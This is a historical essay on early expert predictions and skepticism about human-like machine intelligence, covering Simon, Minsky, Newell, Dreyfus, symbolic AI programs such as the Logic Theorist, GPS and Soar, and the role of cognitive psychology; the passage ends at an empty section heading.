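# Expert skepticism about human-like machine intelligence, and the part cognitive psychology played in the goal

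## What was promised, what was doubted, and what the words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. Researchers founded the field in the mid-1950s, and experts have disagreed ever since about whether and when it will produce a machine with the full range of human abilities. Several of the founders expected such a machine within a few decades. The skeptics included mathematicians, philosophers, psychologists and a fair number of AI researchers. Some thought the methods of the day would fall short, some that the work would take far longer than the optimists expected, and some that such a machine was impossible.

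Psychology matters here because the human mind was the only example of general intelligence that anyone could study. If engineers have to copy it, AI must wait until somebody understands how people think, but the state of psychology hardly matters if they can get the same results another way. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, cites a history of the field in which Newquist writes that the first researchers regarded their ignorance of human thought as a minor problem that a few years' work would solve. Much of the skepticism starts from the view that this problem was neither minor nor quick to solve.

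### The promises

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical planning, such as the scheduling of a factory. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, who worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The printed version is Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contains four predictions for the following ten years:

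1. A digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition."
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem."
3. A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value."
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs."

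The wording of the first three comes from long extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist, and the fourth's comes from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

Besides the four dated predictions about particular feats, Simon made a much larger forecast in the same talk, without giving a date. He said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create," and he expected that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." His evidence was a handful of recent programs, chiefly one that found proofs in logic, and he warned that successful examples were "still very few." In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon named this talk as the source and added that he would make the four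 predictions again.

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Many people date it to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. American Heritage (2001), for example, puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser traced the sentence to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. The bibliography *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* lists *The Shape of Automation* and the earlier *The New Science of Management Decision* as one work under two titles, which probably explains the confusion.

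Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant a machine equal to people across the board. Simon goes on to say in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser's reading seems too generous to Simon. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time on law. In the same way, machines could be able to do every human job while people kept working in the jobs where the machines' cost advantage was smallest. Simon made the two points separately, opening one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically," so his technological claim is about as strong as it sounds.

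The third promise comes from Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Minsky (1967) wrote on the second page of *Computation*, a textbook on the theory of computing, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved." Later writers often drop the first half, which explains what "substantially solved" would mean. Six years earlier, Minsky had been more guarded, saying that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime.

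A much-repeated quotation from Minsky deserves no weight. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years," but Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article: it misspells the name of the robot it is about, credits the robot with abilities it never had, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald."

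### The doubts already in circulation

Objections came at once. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, wrote a *Letter to the Editor* (1958) of the journal that had printed the talk, sarcastically offering would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism," which was never to make negative predictions. He thought it irresponsible to write of machines that think, learn and create without carefully stating what the words meant. Simon and Newell answered the charges one by one in their *Reply* (1958). They wrote that they had offered no special definitions of these words because they "meant by them exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans."

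That answer committed them to more than clever machines. Simon (1971) later spelled this out, explaining that when psychologists of his school say machines think, they mean computers running programs that duplicate human information processing in considerable detail.

Other founders were much more cautious. Claude Shannon created information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which is usually considered the start of the field. In 1961 he described a chart in which the mathematician Ed Moore had placed computer scientists along a line, with those who believed computers were already close to thinking at the left end and those who saw them as glorified slide rules at the right. Moore put Shannon "a little left of center." Shannon granted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it. But he cautioned that the imitation might be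 very slow, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Two years later he judged that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they came at all.

The difficulty of description comes up repeatedly in *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck's (1964) survey of the field for *Fortune*. Arthur Samuel of IBM had programmed a computer to play checkers so well that it consistently beat him, but he held that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than being intelligent does. Oliver Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser observed that people pick out patterns all day without being able to say how. Selfridge and John Kelly of Bell Laboratories, who disagreed about almost everything else, compared AI researchers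 to pioneers at the edge of a new continent: "We have tested our axes on twigs." None of them thought the enterprise hopeless, and Samuel expected that in about twenty years businessmen might talk over problems with computers almost as they did with employees.

Neisser himself went further, arguing that human thought grows with the person who does it, is bound up with feeling, and serves many motives at once. Nobody had found a way to program any of this, and he doubted that anybody soon would. An unnamed researcher told Burck in response that nobody would want to put all that baggage into a machine.

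John Pierce of Bell Laboratories was mainly concerned with timing. At the 1961 discussion where Shannon described Moore's chart, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A year earlier, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider had expected a period in which people and computers would think in partnership before machines could do much alone, and he said it might last ten years or 500.

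Simon and Minsky can't be treated as representative of their field. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications give no timetable, and he suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

### Human-level and human-like

Neisser and the unnamed researcher were arguing about two different goals, matching the results of human thinking and matching its steps. A pocket calculator achieves only the first when it adds. To add 47 and 38, a child of eight adds seven and eight, writes down the five and carries the one, and sometimes forgets to carry. The calculator works in binary and gets 85 every time. A program that added as a child does would have to carry in tens, slow down on long sums and make the same kinds of mistake.

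Human-level AI means a machine that does the full range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, by whatever method. This is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary. Human-like AI means a machine whose inner processes, as well as its results, resemble those of human thinking. A machine could be either one without being the other. For example, a faithful model of an eight-year-old's mind would be human-like but fall well short of an adult's abilities.

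The founders of AI had different goals. Minsky defined the field by results, as the science of making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men" (quoted in Bolter, *Artificial Intelligence*, 1984). Simon also wanted machines to think the way people do. In his memoirs, quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he wrote that he and Newell aimed at simulating human problem solving, "not simply demonstrating how computers could solve hard problems." Three of his four predictions, that a computer would win at chess, prove a theorem and write admired music, could come true without the computer resembling a human mind. The fourth could come true only if programs turned out to be good descriptions of how people think.

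### The psychology behind the fourth prediction

Cognitive psychology is the experimental study of perception, memory, language, learning and reasoning as mental processes. It barely existed under that name in 1957, when the leading school in American psychology was behaviorism. Behaviorists held that a science of psychology should study only what an observer can measure, which meant the stimulus and the response, and they distrusted talk of mental processes between the two.

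A computer program consists entirely of the steps between input and output. Programs appealed to people who wanted to bring mental processes back into psychology, because a program states each step exactly and then either does the task or fails. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) asked that a theory explain "what processes are used, and what mechanisms perform these processes," which behaviorism had no means of doing.

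The change was slow. Baars, in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* (1986), describes it as partly a matter of euphemism, with psychologists writing "memory" when they meant "mental representation" and "selective attention" when they meant "consciousness." They tied each modest term to precise experiments and returned to the bolder terms later. They were even slower to adopt computers. Simon and his colleagues at Carnegie had money for simulation research from about 1961, but he recalled that most of the younger psychologists there "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared." Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies owned a computer but by 1969 had not used it to simulate thinking. In the mid-1960s the computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the mind as a kind of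 computer only once they had computers of their own, in the late 1970s. Minsky also dated the growth of cognitive psychology to the 1970s and 1980s.

In the 1960s, anyone who wanted to build a human-like machine had to draw on psychology, which had only recently returned to studying mental processes.

### Three kinds of system

In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules that operate on explicit symbols, which may stand for words, chess pieces or statements in logic. Such programs usually cannot try every possibility. Burck puts the number of possible choices in a game of checkers at 10^40, more than the fastest computer could ever try. Programmers therefore supply heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing a solution. Simon based his hopes on such programs.

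A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns from examples, adjusting the strengths of its connections until its answers improve. Nobody has to write rules for recognizing the letter A, for instance. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network at Cornell, the Perceptron, which learned to recognize letters and numbers. As late as 2001, American Heritage described typical networks as having thousands of artificial neurons, compared with more than 10 billion real ones in a brain.

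A large language model is a very large neural network. Engineers first train it to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. They do not write rules of grammar or reasoning into it, so an argument against hand-written rules does not automatically apply to it.

### How strong a doubt is, and how long a generation

Skeptical claims come in three strengths, and different evidence counts against each.

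A method claim is that a particular approach will not produce human-like machine intelligence. Shannon's suspicion about pattern recognition on the computers of 1961 is an example. The success of a different approach does not refute such a claim, and may even support it.

A date claim is that no method will get there by a given time. It stands or falls when the time is up.

A "never" claim says that no machine will ever have human-like intelligence. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing argued against one such claim: "You cannot make a machine to think for you." Ten years later the librarian Mortimer Taube based another on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove. Muehlhauser answers that if human brains are intelligent despite the theorem, it is hard to see why machines could not be. One working machine would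 refute a never claim, but failed attempts to build one cannot prove it, however many there are.

The wording of a skeptical claim does not always show how strong the claim is. Muehlhauser notes that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of the 1960s, often said something was impossible for a "digital computer" when the context shows he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. His claim was therefore about those techniques, although read literally it says that no digital computer could ever do the thing.

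The promises also need careful dating, and the phrase "within a generation" in Minsky's 1967 promise is ambiguous. In 1964 Burck reported that Minsky expected computers to be in many ways smarter than people in thirty years. In the preface to his 1967 book, Minsky wrote that man had "within a single generation" come to share the world with computers, which were then a little over twenty years old. A generation can fairly be read as twenty-five to thirty years, which puts the deadline for his promise between 1992 and 1997. The deadline for Simon's four predictions was November 1967, and the deadline for his claim about all human work was 1980. His "visible future" has no deadline.

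## The view that thinking is symbol processing and can be programmed

Simon and Newell's confidence in 1957 came from their theory that a person solving a problem holds symbols in memory and changes them step by step according to definite rules, as a computer can. If thinking requires nothing more, a machine can think once somebody writes the right rules, and a programmer can find many of them by watching people solve problems.

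They came to this theory through work on air defense. At RAND in the early 1950s, Newell helped build a full-scale copy of an Air Force early warning station, where researchers could study how the crew made decisions. The laboratory had no equipment for simulating radar screens, so Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw used a calculating machine to print maps of moving aircraft. Simon (1997) writes in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, that all three men learned from the maps that computers could do more than arithmetic. In 1954 Newell heard Selfridge describe a working program that learned to recognize letters, and immediately committed himself to studying thought by simulating it.

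### The Logic Theorist

The first result was the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon took their test problems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. They first tried out the design on people. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acted as one subroutine. The computer produced its first proof on August 9, 1956.

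A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is an axiom, an already proved theorem or a consequence of earlier statements. The rules of logic settle which steps are legal but leave open which are useful. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backward from the statement it had to prove, trying several methods in a fixed order:

- **Substitution:** look for a known theorem that becomes the target when one expression replaces another.
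- **Detachment:** to prove B, look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B," and then try to prove A.
- **Chaining:** to prove "a implies c," look for a known theorem "a implies b," and then try to prove "b implies c." A second version works from the other end.

Newell and colleagues trace how the program proves a simple theorem, "p implies p." Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds a theorem of the right form, but the program would then have to prove p, which is impossible because p can be any statement, true or false. Chaining then finds the known theorem "p implies (p or p)." That leaves "(p or p) implies p," which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

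In the main experiment, the Logic Theorist received the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia* in order and stored each one it proved. It proved 38 of them, or 73 percent. About half the proofs took less than a minute, and the slowest took 45 minutes. The researchers' main exhaustive method would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes.

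The researchers were just as interested in how the program behaved as it worked. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With its memory cleared, it could not prove the theorem, but when the researchers gave it one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in 15 minutes. Students also do better when given intermediate steps. But earlier theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes when the program had all the earlier theorems to try, and only 15 when it had the axioms and a single theorem. Nobody had deliberately programmed this effect. It resembled what psychologists called "set," people's tendency to continue with one approach and miss a better one.

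Newell and colleagues held that the program describes a person's behavior as a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, not merely by analogy. They admitted that they had not fitted it to human data and had chosen its basic operations partly for convenience. They also knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. They answered that nobody else had fully specified a way to find such proofs, apart from exhaustive search, which was far too slow, and that a theory shown to work deserves more credit than one that has not been.

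This is a good reason to take the program seriously, but only if the program has no rival. The experiment showed that heuristic search is enough to find these proofs. Determining whether students find them that way took separate evidence about the steps people go through.

### Thinking aloud, and the General Problem Solver

A single step of thought may last only a few hundred milliseconds, and observers can't see it. From 1957, Newell and colleagues asked people to talk while they solved problems and used the transcripts, called think-aloud protocols, as evidence of the steps. Psychologists had rejected introspection as unreliable decades earlier, so Newell and colleagues had to defend the method. They argued that thinking aloud differs from introspection, in which a person offers a theory of his own mind. Thinking aloud is simply behavior, like circling an answer on a test, and the researcher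 has to work out what it reveals.

*In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a survey of Newell's research by two of his collaborators, reports that the protocols showed people working on logic problems to be more goal-directed than the Logic Theorist. People chose each step to reduce the difference between their current state and their goal. In the summer of 1957, Newell and Simon extracted this method from one person's protocol. They called it means-ends analysis and built a new program around it, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

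Laird and Rosenbloom explain the method with a trip from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California:

1. Compare the present state with the goal. The traveler is in Pittsburgh and wants to be in Menlo Park.
2. Find the most important difference, which is a distance of more than 2,000 miles.
3. Choose an operator, meaning an action that reduces this kind of difference. For such a distance, the operator is a commercial flight.
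4. Try to apply it. This fails, because the traveler is not at the airport and has no ticket.
5. Make it a subgoal to remove the obstacle, and go back to the first step.

The difference is now the distance to the airport, which the traveler can cover by cab. To take a cab he has to be on the street, and he can start by walking to the door, which needs no further preparation. He then completes the subgoals one after another until he can board the plane. After landing, he uses the same procedure for the last few miles.

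The five steps are not specific to travel. For each new kind of problem, a programmer supplied the possible states, the operators and a list of which operators reduce which differences, and GPS applied the same steps. The case for calling GPS general rested on this separation of method from subject matter.

To compare programs with people, Newell and Simon turned each protocol into a diagram of what the person knew at each point and what he did next. One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which every letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. One subject concluded that T is 0, then tried R = 7 and inferred that L is 3. But L can also be 8, since 8 + 8 plus the carried 1 is 17, and 8 is the correct value. A program meant as a theory of this person has to make the same mistake, even though a program written only to solve the puzzle does not.

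GPS matched the protocols only partly. People relied heavily on means-ends analysis, but those working on logic problems also ignored the details for a while, sketched a plan and then filled it in. Newell and Simon gave GPS a planning stage to imitate this, yet Laird and Rosenbloom write that no version switched between plan and detail as flexibly as the subjects did. In the letter puzzles, many choices depended on small pieces of knowledge that people used when it applied, rather than on the distance from the goal. Newell and Simon kept the idea of heuristic search and concluded that they needed a better account of what controls it.

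The evidence was also less independent than it looked. The researchers had derived means-ends analysis from a protocol, so that protocol could not also test it, and the comparison relied on people to judge what each remark meant. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes an attempt to automate that judgment with a program that inferred a subject's changing state of knowledge from the transcript. The program became fairly competent on letter puzzles, but a planned successor never worked well enough to use. Dreyfus attacked the protocol evidence much more broadly.

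### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1975 Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and used their lecture to state the theory behind all this work. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), the printed version, makes the physical symbol system hypothesis its central claim: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

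They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, called an expression. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

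Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system could be organized to show general intelligence. They used "necessary" to mean that every generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They meant intelligence with the same scope as human action, so the hypothesis is about human-level AI.

Anyone who accepts this view has good reason to be optimistic. General-purpose computers are already symbol systems, so nobody has to invent a new kind of machine. The remaining work is to make the system large enough and organize it properly. If people are symbol systems too, researchers can look for that organization in human behavior, as Newell and Simon had done with means-ends analysis. Early progress also looked encouraging. Within ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from merely making legal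 moves to competing with serious amateurs, and researchers had moved on to language, vision and speech. Newell and Simon saw no limits yet, and they attributed the pace of progress mainly to modest resources and the labor of building each system.

However, the hypothesis that some organization of symbols would produce general intelligence does not imply how long people will need to find it. Newell and Simon's second hypothesis, on heuristic search, illustrates the difficulty. They analyzed a problem as a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. In chess, everybody knows the test, which is checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A system with limited time therefore has to search, and its success depends on heuristics that somebody must first discover.

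Necessity is the riskier half of the claim, because a single generally intelligent system of another kind would refute it. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, but that theory is valuable even though many diseases have other causes. They accepted that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could decide. Part of their evidence was that neither behaviorism nor its rivals in psychology had specified a mechanism that could produce intelligence. Like the argument for the Logic Theorist, this one loses its force once somebody builds a working alternative.

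### Did the computer shape the psychology?

The case for necessity relied on psychology, where symbol-processing models had come to dominate research on problem solving and long-term memory by 1975. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that the psychologists' theory itself came from the computer, which would make this agreement less impressive.

They call the pattern "tools to theories." Scientists who use a tool every day come to think their subject works like the tool, and their colleagues accept the idea once they use the tool too. Their other example is statistics. Psychologists made statistical inference a standard part of their research around 1955, and theories that treat perception itself as statistical inference became generally accepted only afterward.

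Simon learned to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954, and later that summer began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also quote his explanation of a program he used to model memorizing. Because computers do one thing at a time, he wrote, "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings."

Simon replied to their argument in letters. He liked its general thrust ("right on!") but found it too one-sided. He thought only people who were already trying to describe humans as information processors could have seen what the computer offered, and he pointed to the studies of organizations at Carnegie and of air defense crews at RAND. He also insisted that his programs were theories with the same standing as the equations of physics, and he refused to call the mind-as-computer idea a metaphor.

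The dates support Simon on the first point, since the RAND study was running in 1952, two years before he learned to program. His remark about doing one thing at a time supports Gigerenzer and Goldstein, because he attributed a property of the machine to the mind without first observing it in people. A theory can be true wherever it comes from, but if psychologists took their concepts from programs, the resemblance between their theories and programs is weak evidence that people work like programs. The evidence has to come from how people behave, so the protocols and experiments matter more.

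### McCarthy's logic

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, also took a symbolic approach but did not set out to copy people. Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that McCarthy and Minsky had independently thought of using computers for symbolic processes, but took formal logic as their model and "had no glimpse of heuristic search."

In McCarthy's approach, a programmer writes down what the machine should know as sentences in logic, and the machine deduces what to do. For the trip to Menlo Park, the programmer might write that a person with a ticket who is at the airport can board a plane, and that a cab takes a person from the street to the airport. The machine then derives a series of actions that must end in Menlo Park if the sentences are true. The actions don't have to follow the order in which a traveler would think of them.

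Despite its name, the Logic Theorist used guided trial and error to find proofs in logic. Newell and Simon insisted that discovering a proof is not itself a process of deduction.

McCarthy could do without a theory of how people think, but he needed to know how a machine could do what people do, and he was far from confident about that. In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, McCarthy (1971) described knowledge in both fields as primitive and wrote that people perform many tasks for which nobody had a clear idea of a mechanism.

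### Production systems

GPS tended to pursue a subgoal of a subgoal of a subgoal, and the top level of the program had no way to regain control. Newell and Simon found a remedy in their diagrams of the protocols. When they wrote down the conditions under which a person took each step, they ended up with a collection of if-then rules. Such a rule is called a production, and a program made of them is a production system.

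A production system keeps its rules in long-term memory and the current situation in working memory. Whenever the "if" part of a rule matches the situation, the rule can change working memory, which may allow another rule to match. No master program calls the rules in order. Newell compared this to a group of workers who all watch the same blackboard and write on it when they have something to add.

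Four rules are enough to add 47 and 38 on paper, starting with the right-hand column:

1. IF the current column has no total, THEN add its digits and any carry.
2. IF the total is ten or more and the column has no answer, THEN write the last digit and carry one to the next column.
3. IF the total is below ten and the column has no answer, THEN write the total.
4. IF the column has an answer and there is another column to its left, THEN move to that column.

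The first rule produces 15, the second writes 5 and carries one, and the fourth moves left. The first rule then produces 8, the third writes it, and the system stops at 85 because no rule matches. If the second rule writes the digit but doesn't carry, the system produces 75, the same mistake a child makes by forgetting to carry. A modeler can therefore represent a person's knowledge one rule at a time, and a misunderstanding as a missing or faulty rule.

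Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) brought together the protocols, GPS and production systems. They described human problem solving as heuristic search through a space of possible states, and held that the task and a person's goals and knowledge determine much of what the person does. They confessed to "a strong premonition" that the mind is organized much like a production system.

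The main tasks in the book were letter puzzles, logic and chess. Each has fixed symbols, explicit rules and a clear test of success, unlike settling a quarrel or choosing a career. Simon argued in 1973 that there is no real boundary between the two types of problem and that AI would need no new kinds of process for the looser type. He may have been right, but the book's experiments could not establish this.

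### Newell's complaint about "20 questions"

Newell soon had doubts about the psychology that a human-like machine would have to draw on. At a Carnegie symposium, his job was to comment on papers by some of his favorite experimenters. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), he praised the papers highly and then asked what they would add up to.

Newell listed 59 phenomena psychologists had discovered, from the moon illusion to people's habit of confusing similar-sounding items in short-term memory. He also listed 24 either-or questions, such as nature or nurture, and serial or parallel processing. He said psychologists worked as if they were playing Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions, but their questions never got answered. For instance, people who hear two different lists at once, one in each ear, find it easier to report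 one whole list and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Researchers had written hundreds of papers about this over 18 years, and while Newell was preparing his comments, a new issue of *Science* arrived with another explanation.

Newell blamed this on psychologists rarely putting the results of different experiments together and often not knowing what method their subjects were using. People can do the same task in different ways, and an experimenter who averages over those ways may find a regularity that is true of nobody. For example, if each person in a group learns something all at once, but on different trials, the group's average score rises smoothly, as if everybody had learned gradually. Newell argued that psychologists lacked a theory of the mind's control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next. Without one, somebody could always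 think of another way the subjects might have done the task.

He proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task, study all of one complex task, such as chess, or write a single program that performs many different tasks, such as all the parts of an intelligence test. Simon maintained that psychologists could win the game of 20 questions. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, this was the two men's only public disagreement in 35 years of working together.

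This criticism is especially telling because Newell himself believed that the mind is an information-processing system and admired the experiments. Yet he was not convinced that thirty more years of them would reveal how the mind works. He was much happier with AI, where he saw each new program do what its predecessors had done and more. His complaint is therefore a reason to expect a long wait for human-like AI, though not necessarily for human-level AI.

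### Soar and ACT-R

Newell spent his last decade on the third remedy. He built Soar with Laird and Rosenbloom. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a set of mechanisms for memory, control and learning that is supposed to stay the same from task to task while only the knowledge changes.

Soar is a production system that searches for solutions as GPS did. At each step it determines which operators it can apply. If there are none, or if there are several and it has no basis for choosing, it reaches an impasse. Soar then sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse, and when it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule, a process Newell's group called "chunking." The next time a similar situation comes up, the rule applies at once and no impasse occurs.

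Soar learns only by chunking, yet its learning follows a well-established law of human practice, as Simon notes. Across a wide range of skills, the time *T* that a person needs for a task falls with the number of practice trials *N* according to a power law, *T* = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *a* and *b* are positive constants, so each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion. If going from 10 trials to 20 saves a fifth of the time, so does going from 100 to 200. Soar's builders also used it to recreate part of R1, a production system that the Digital Equipment Corporation used every day to configure computers.

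ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed from an earlier architecture called ACT*, also combines production rules with a memory for facts. Each fact has an activation level that rises when the system uses the fact and then decays. This level determines how quickly and reliably the system recalls the fact. Researchers have used ACT-R to predict response times and errors in memory experiments, mental arithmetic and the learning of algebra. Simon observed that each such architecture grows out of one core activity, which was memory for meaning in ACT* and problem solving in Soar.

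Neither ACT-R nor Soar became a general intelligence. ACT-R's users mostly wanted to explain human data, and they wrote new rules for each task they modeled. Newell had larger ambitions for Soar but introduced it only as "a candidate unified theory" of cognition. Soar's chunking mainly turned slow reasoning into fast rules, so it depended on knowledge the system already had or could work out.

Newell's group had already had trouble supplying that knowledge. In the mid-1970s they decided that nobody could write a very large production system by hand, so they tried to build one that would learn everything from instruction. None of the resulting programs grew to a reasonable size or could take general instructions, and Newell called the project "a first-class failure." GPS had a more basic limitation, because a programmer had to decide in advance which actions and features of the situation mattered.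 For the trip to Menlo Park, the programmer had already decided that tickets and distances mattered and that the color of the cab did not.

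## Dreyfus's view that human understanding cannot be written down as rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought that a programmer who decides in advance what matters has already done the work that requires intelligence, and that no digital program could do that work. He first argued this in an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. In the paper that followed, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold.

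While other philosophers debated whether a perfect robot would be conscious or a machine could fall in love, Dreyfus asked whether a digital computer could play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognize patterns, as children can. He concluded that it could do so only when the task did not require certain human abilities.

### Early success and later stagnation

Dreyfus found the same history in four fields. In chess, a group at Los Alamos had a program in 1956 that played legal moves on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. Dreyfus wrote that nine years later, the only improvement was that machines now played poorly on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In problem solving, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver appeared quickly, but by the end of 1962 Newell was listing basic difficulties in organizing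 such programs and admitting that most remained unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time.

Machine translation had the earliest success and the clearest failure. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. Oettinger then concluded that the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation was grim. In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognize hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually had to tell them which features to look for. In 1957 one researcher promised that within about two years a device would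 read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates for such a device were five years, and in 1963 Oettinger foresaw only machines that could read very uniform print, such as ordinary typing.

Dreyfus thought AI was progressing slowly because its method was wrong, rather than because the task was hard. In his view, AI researchers were like a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree.

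Seymour Papert, one of Minsky's colleagues at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of the field's earliest work, and so was bound to see a dramatic start and little afterward. Cost had held back print readers, and by 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale. Papert also asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, a question Dreyfus had never considered. Papert was right on this point, because a few years of poor results from small programs on small machines are weak evidence of a permanent limit. But those results were good evidence against the researchers' own timetables.

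### What people do instead of searching

Dreyfus's second argument concerned how people avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs. He began with a chess player whose protocol Simon had quoted. The player notices that his opponent has left a rook undefended, then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it. He was more interested in how the player noticed the rook. The player can't have checked every piece and all its possible defenders, because people seem to consider well under 100 positions when analyzing a move. Dreyfus thought the board as a whole had drawn the player's attention to the rook. He explained this by fringe consciousness, a marginal awareness of many things at once that changes how the thing at the center of attention looks. For example, the front of a familiar house looks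 thicker than a mere facade because one is dimly aware of the house behind it.

Dreyfus asked why, if the player had been counting out unconsciously, he would stop at the rook and continue by slow, conscious steps instead of waiting for the best move to pop into his head. But a fast, rough process can propose candidates for a slow, accurate one to check. Papert noted that chess programs already worked somewhat like this, with one part that picked out plausible moves and another that searched their consequences. The example shows that something comes before the search, but not that a computer can't do that step.

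The second ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic problems. They classed eight of the twelve operators as essential, because these made large changes to an expression, and four as inessential. The program ignored the inessential ones, solved the simplified problem and used the solution as a plan for the full one. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had sorted the operators before the programming began. The psychologist Max Wertheimer had called this kind of sorting "insight", and Dreyfus found that nobody had suggested how a machine might do it.

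The third was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean pressing close when an adult says it to a child in a crowd, and staying a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. People make the words as precise as the occasion requires and leave the rest vague. Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had studied machine translation and given up on fully automating it. In the example, a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the text says, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, since a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to work this out. He dismissed the idea of giving the computer a universal encyclopedia because he thought the number of facts people know is, in a certain sense, infinite.

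Dreyfus thought that recognizing complex patterns took all three abilities. A person can see that an unfamiliar painting is a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical Cézanne, even if the two share no exactly similar trait. Papert replied that if "exactly similar" is meant strictly, two views of the same face share no trait either, and even the crudest program doesn't require such a match. If it is meant loosely, a program can measure two noses and find both larger than average. He also saw no reason a program could not compare faces through intermediate cases, since Thomas Evans had already written one that solved geometric analogies by finding ways to turn one figure into another.

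### The evidence from cognitive simulation

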